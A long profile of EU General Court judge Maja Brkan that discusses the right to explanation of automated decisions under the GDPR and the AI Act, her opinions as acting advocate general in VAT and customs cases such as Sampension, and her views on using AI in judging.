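A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Brkan had also preferred case-by-case balancing to a fixed order of priority.

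### The AI Act and the plan to amend the GDPR

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

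This right is wider than the GDPR's in two ways. It applies even if a human made the final decision, so the argument over rubber-stamping matters less, and it does not require personal data. Brkan and Bonnet had asked for something close to this, and Brkan's policy brief with Golunova had also called for a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mostly adds to the Court's reading of Article 15.

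The AI Act's right to an explanation still covers only some automated decisions. University admissions are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an applicant rejected with the help of a neural network can ask for an explanation. A program that only averages marks probably does not count as AI under the Act, though the GDPR may apply to it. A passenger injured in a self-driving car on an icy road has no right to an explanation under either law. Self-driving cars are not on the Act's list, and Article 86 expressly excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, including those that manage road traffic.

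Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the Act and the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but not Article 86. If the right applies before the definition does, a company could argue that it is not yet using any high-risk system.

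The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which is close to the reading of "necessary" that Brkan suggested in 2018. The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Since the Court has placed the right to an explanation within the right of access, this could give companies a new reason to refuse explanations.

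Neither change was law by mid-November 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU had agreed its position on 21 October but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they reach a deal, Article 22 keeps the wording that Brkan analysed.

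## Judge, acting advocate general and professor since 2021

### How a judge reaches the General Court

Each EU country has two judges at the General Court. When Slovenia nominated Brkan, both its seats were empty because the panel that vets candidates had rejected two Slovenians in the previous two years, according to The Slovenia Times' *Maja Brkan endorsed as nominee for EU General Court judge*.

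The selection began in Ljubljana, where the Judicial Council endorsed Brkan and President Borut Pahor consulted the parliamentary parties and formally nominated her. She needed at least 46 votes in the 90-seat National Assembly and received 78 in a secret ballot, with six against and three invalid. There was little debate because the parties had already given her strong support.

The vote only made her Slovenia's candidate. The vetting panel, named after Article 255 of the EU treaty, then examines each candidate and gives the national governments an opinion. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Member states' representatives appoint a judge to the Court of Justice*, candidates' independence must be beyond doubt, and they must have the ability required for high judicial office. They do not need to have been judges before, and Brkan had not been one.

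She told Maastricht University that the selection process took about a year and resembled an application for a large academic grant. She enjoyed the intensive hearing, where a committee tested her knowledge and her capacity to reflect, but found other parts stressful. In her view, a candidate needs ability and also has to be in the right place at the right time.

The governments appointed Brkan by common accord on 27 May 2021, and she took office on 6 July, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Formal sitting of the Court of Justice* (2021). Judges normally serve six years, but she took a seat partway through a term that ended on 31 August 2025. The governments have since renewed her mandate until 31 August 2031. On the day of the renewal, they also filled the seat of Marko Ilešič, the judge she had once worked for, who had died in office.

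The General Court publishes no dissents, so a government that dislikes a ruling cannot tell whether "its" judge supported it. This matters because governments decide whether to renew judges' terms. The lack of published dissents also makes it hard to infer Brkan's own views from the judgments she has joined since 2021, because she may have written the reasoning or been outvoted on it. Her signed opinions as an advocate general are better evidence of her views.

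### Preliminary rulings at the General Court

Since October 2024, the General Court has had the power to give preliminary rulings in six fields: value added tax (VAT), excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, passenger compensation, and greenhouse gas allowance trading. The reform was meant to reduce the Court of Justice's caseload, as BDO's *EU General Court clarifies VAT deduction timing linked to invoice receipt* notes.

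National courts still send every question to the Court of Justice, which passes those in the six fields to the General Court but keeps any case that raises a separate question about the treaties, general principles of law or the Charter. Data protection is not one of the six fields. Brkan therefore gives opinions on tax and customs, while questions on the subjects she spent years researching stay with the Court of Justice.

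A preliminary ruling guides courts in every member state, and the parties have no ordinary appeal against it. The legislator wanted these cases to get the same independent analysis as at the Court of Justice, which has eleven full-time advocates general. The General Court has none, so its judges elect colleagues to act as advocates general.

In October 2024 the General Court's judges chose Brkan and the Spanish judge José Martín y Pérez de Nanclares as advocates general for preliminary ruling cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Partial transfer of jurisdiction from the Court of Justice* (2024). Ten other judges took turns on the five-member panel that decided these cases. On 17 September 2025 the judges re-elected both advocates general until 31 August 2028, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Election of the Judges* (2025). Brkan still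 sits as a judge in the General Court's other cases, but not in preliminary ruling cases.

The Court of Justice can also review a General Court ruling that threatens the unity or consistency of EU law. In March 2026 it decided to review a judgment on when a business may deduct VAT if the invoice arrives late. An advocate general at the Court of Justice has since proposed a different answer, according to PwC's *Deduction of input VAT* (2026).

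### A sailing boat, groundnut oil and home loans

In March 2017 a man living in Switzerland towed his sailing boat into Germany to have its outboard motor serviced, and did not clear the boat through customs. The German authorities charged him customs duty and import VAT. He paid, had the work done and took the boat home in May without having sailed it in the EU. He then challenged the bill, and Germany's Federal Fiscal Court asked the EU courts in Luxembourg whether he had owed anything.

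Brkan gave her opinion on 3 June 2026. VATupdate's *On June 3, 2026, the General Court issued the AG Opinion* (2026) summarises it. The owner argued that his boat had never entered the EU's "economic network", the condition for import VAT. Brkan answered that potential consumption is enough, so the tax is due once goods are in the country without customs supervision, even if nobody uses or sells them there. The owner could have avoided the tax with an authorisation for inward processing, a procedure that lets goods in untaxed for repair and re-export. He had none but was trying to get one retroactively, and Brkan thought this could still spare him the tax.

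The customs duty depended on the meaning of "use", because a customs debt can lapse if the goods leave again unused. Earlier case law had defined use as anything beyond the processing that customs had authorised. Customs had authorised nothing here, so Brkan concluded that even a repair was use.

This reading makes the rule easy to apply, because customs officers do not have to find out what an owner did with a boat after it crossed the border. It also gives "use" an unusually broad meaning, since few people would say that a boat in a workshop is in use. An owner without an authorisation would avoid the debt only if nobody worked on the boat at all.

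She was just as strict in a case about groundnut oil. A German company had permission to send crude oil to Switzerland for processing and to pay reduced duty when it came back. The permission named certain German customs offices, but the company declared the oil at a Dutch one. Brkan proposed denying the relief because the Dutch authorities had never agreed to take part, as VATupdate reports. The General Court reached the same result on 15 April 2026, reasoning that the named offices are responsible for checking that the returning goods are made from the exported ones. Deloitte Legal's *Import duty exemption under OPR requires prior export at authorised customs office* accepts the outcome but warns against generalising from it. In the firm's view, courts must still ask in each case whether a formal mistake is serious enough to justify denying relief.

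The General Court also followed Brkan on whether VAT applies to managing home loans. A Finnish bank sold most of its mortgages to its own subsidiary, which used them as security for bonds. The bank continued to manage the loans for a fee. EU law exempts the management of credit from VAT if the lender does it. In her opinion of 25 February 2026, Brkan interpreted this exemption as covering only the current lender, so the bank had to charge VAT on its fee, according to Wolf Theiss' *Securitisation of loans*. Wolf Theiss' *VAT treatment of loan management services* reports that the Court confirmed her interpretation on 17 June.

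### The case in which the Court disagreed

Sampension, a Danish life insurer, owned 94 per cent of the company that handled its administration, and two pension funds owned the rest. The company charged Sampension VAT on its services. Most businesses can deduct such VAT from the VAT they owe on their own sales, but many insurance services are exempt, so Sampension could not recover all of it. Danish VAT is 25 per cent, so an insurer with only exempt sales would lose 250,000 kroner on a fee of 1 million.

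If the two companies could register as a "VAT group", the tax authority would treat them as a single taxpayer and the charge would no longer apply. Danish law allows this for companies with exempt activities only if one member owns 100 per cent of the others. Sampension had met that condition until the pension funds bought their shares in 2017. It applied to register again in 2019, and the authorities refused.

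The first paragraph of Article 11 of the VAT Directive lets a state allow groups of companies with close financial, economic and organisational links. The second lets it take measures against tax evasion or avoidance through such groups. Brkan analysed the two paragraphs separately, much as she had insisted on separating the two sentences of Article 52(1) of the Charter.

She found that Denmark could not base its rule on the first paragraph, because a majority holding is already a close financial link. The question under the second paragraph was avoidance, not evasion, because Sampension had done nothing illegal. Brkan defined avoidance objectively, as a tax advantage that does not fit the purpose of the scheme, whatever the taxpayer intended. In her view, that purpose was to simplify administration and stop companies from splitting themselves up to gain tax benefits, not to create new benefits.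 Sampension's saving was therefore a form of avoidance that Denmark could in principle prevent, as VATupdate explains.

Other advocates general had suggested that another aim of VAT groups is to keep tax from influencing whether a company does a job itself or gives it to a subsidiary. Brkan replied that the Court of Justice had never accepted this. She argued that if every effect of the scheme counted as one of its aims, a state would have no avoidance left to prevent.

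But she had doubts about the Danish rule itself, because a wholly owned subsidiary brings the same saving and Denmark allows it. She left the Danish court to decide whether the rule was consistent and treated similar companies alike, and whether a milder one would be enough. She proposed answering that EU law permits the rule if it passes these tests.

On 15 July 2026, the General Court of the European Union's *Asunto T‑268/25* (2026) reversed the starting point, holding that EU law prohibits the rule unless it is a necessary and appropriate way to fight evasion or avoidance. The judges agreed with Brkan about the first paragraph and shared her doubts about consistency, but they rejected her view of avoidance. They held that a tax saving is not in itself avoidance, because it follows necessarily from a state's own decision to allow VAT groups.

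The Court has the better argument here. On Brkan's definition, an insurer commits avoidance just by joining a group, since the saving is automatic. It is odd to offer companies a scheme and then call its normal effect an abuse. Her opinion does have the advantage of giving the second paragraph a definite use, whereas Denmark must now show a real risk of avoidance without knowing exactly what would count as such a risk.

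Sampension may gain little from its victory, because the Court also held that companies cannot rely on Article 11 directly against a state. The Danish court must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as it can, but the wording "100 per cent" leaves little room for interpretation. Brkan's opinion had not dealt with this second question.

Brkan sided with the tax authorities in all four opinions, though only conditionally in the Danish case. This is weak evidence that she generally favours them, because EU courts have long interpreted tax exemptions and customs reliefs strictly, and most advocates general would also start from a strict interpretation.

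### The Maastricht chair and "Sarah"

Brkan returned to Maastricht part-time on 1 November 2023 as endowed professor of Digitalisation and EU Law. She gives guest lectures, supervises master's theses and helps develop the faculty's courses in the field, according to Maastricht University's *Appointment of Maja Brkan as endowed professor of Digitalisation and EU Law*. She likes that students ask difficult questions, "just like in the courtroom".

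She gave her inaugural lecture, "Digitalisation and EU fundamental rights: the good, the bad and the opaque", on 29 November 2024. According to Maastricht University's *Inaugural lecture by prof.dr. Maja Brkan*, it covered the rise of generative AI and its effects on Charter rights. The programme in the university's *Inaugural lecture Prof. dr. Maja Brkan* also included explainable AI, remedies for individuals, and the cases *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the second of which the Court of Justice decided three months after the lecture.

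Brkan introduced the right to an explanation by showing the audience an avatar called Sarah, whose application for an Erasmus exchange scholarship had been rejected by an algorithm. In the interview, she said everyone should know that national authorities must explain decisions made with high-risk algorithms, and that "you always have the right to ask for a human to review the decision".

"Always" goes further than the law. Article 22 of the GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or on consent. Public authorities usually rely on a law that authorises the decision, in which case the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The non-binding preamble suggests that these should include human intervention. If an official really made the decision, with a computer's help, Article 22 does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would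 still entitle some people to an explanation, but it does not mention human review.

Sarah might not get the explanation under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that decide on admission to education and on essential public benefits, and a grant for a semester abroad doesn't clearly fit either category. She would probably have to rely on the GDPR. In most countries she could also appeal to the authority or to a court, where a person would look at her case. Brkan's statement is therefore roughly correct as advice to the public, but the right to human review often comes from ordinary administrative law.

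Her other example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm to pick out applications for checking, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Brkan said that, as far as she knew, the victims did not know that an algorithm had played a part. She suggested that universities could teach a wider public about its rights.

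The scandal also shows the limits of human review. Officials checked the applications that the algorithm had flagged, but the injustice still happened. A reviewer who does not know why the algorithm flagged a file is unlikely to notice that the flag was wrong. This supports the priority Brkan's research gives to explanation as the safeguard that makes the others usable.

### Artificial intelligence in judging

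Brkan's colleagues in Maastricht call her "close to AI efficient", but her own experience makes her sceptical about using AI to decide cases. She often discusses cases with her chambers before nine in the morning, and finds that a seemingly small case can be hard because two outcomes are possible. In her view, a judge who is unsure should take more time and dig deeper until she manages to "crack" the case. Much of this thinking happens away from the office, for instance on a walk in the countryside.

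This describes well how a careful person reaches a decision, but it is an incomplete argument against AI. People need time for their thoughts to settle, but that does not mean every decision-maker needs time to reach a sound decision. Her academic work contains a stronger objection. A judgment has to give the reasons that actually decided the case, and an AI system can produce a convincing account that leaves them out.

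The best case for AI in courts is that it could reduce delays by assisting judges. The owner of the sailing boat was still waiting for an answer nine years after his trip to Germany. Sampension applied in January 2019 and got its preliminary ruling in July 2026, but the Danish court still had to decide the dispute. The proceedings in Luxembourg took only about fifteen months of that time, so the larger gains would have to come from national courts and tribunals. Software that finds precedents, translates documents and summarises long submissions could shorten the wait and free time for the slow thinking that Brkan values.

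Brkan also said that a judge should listen most to the person she agrees with least, because that person may improve her reasoning or change her mind. An AI system might even help with this, since a judge could ask it for the strongest arguments against her draft before showing the draft to colleagues.

The danger is that a judge who begins with a machine's draft may never form a view of her own. Her signature would then mean as little as that of the bank employee who approves whatever the computer proposes. The AI Act's position is close to Brkan's. It classes systems that help judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, and its preamble allows AI to support judges but not to replace them. Brkan has not said how a court could tell from a finished judgment whether AI had supported the judge or replaced her, and the Act does not provide a method either.
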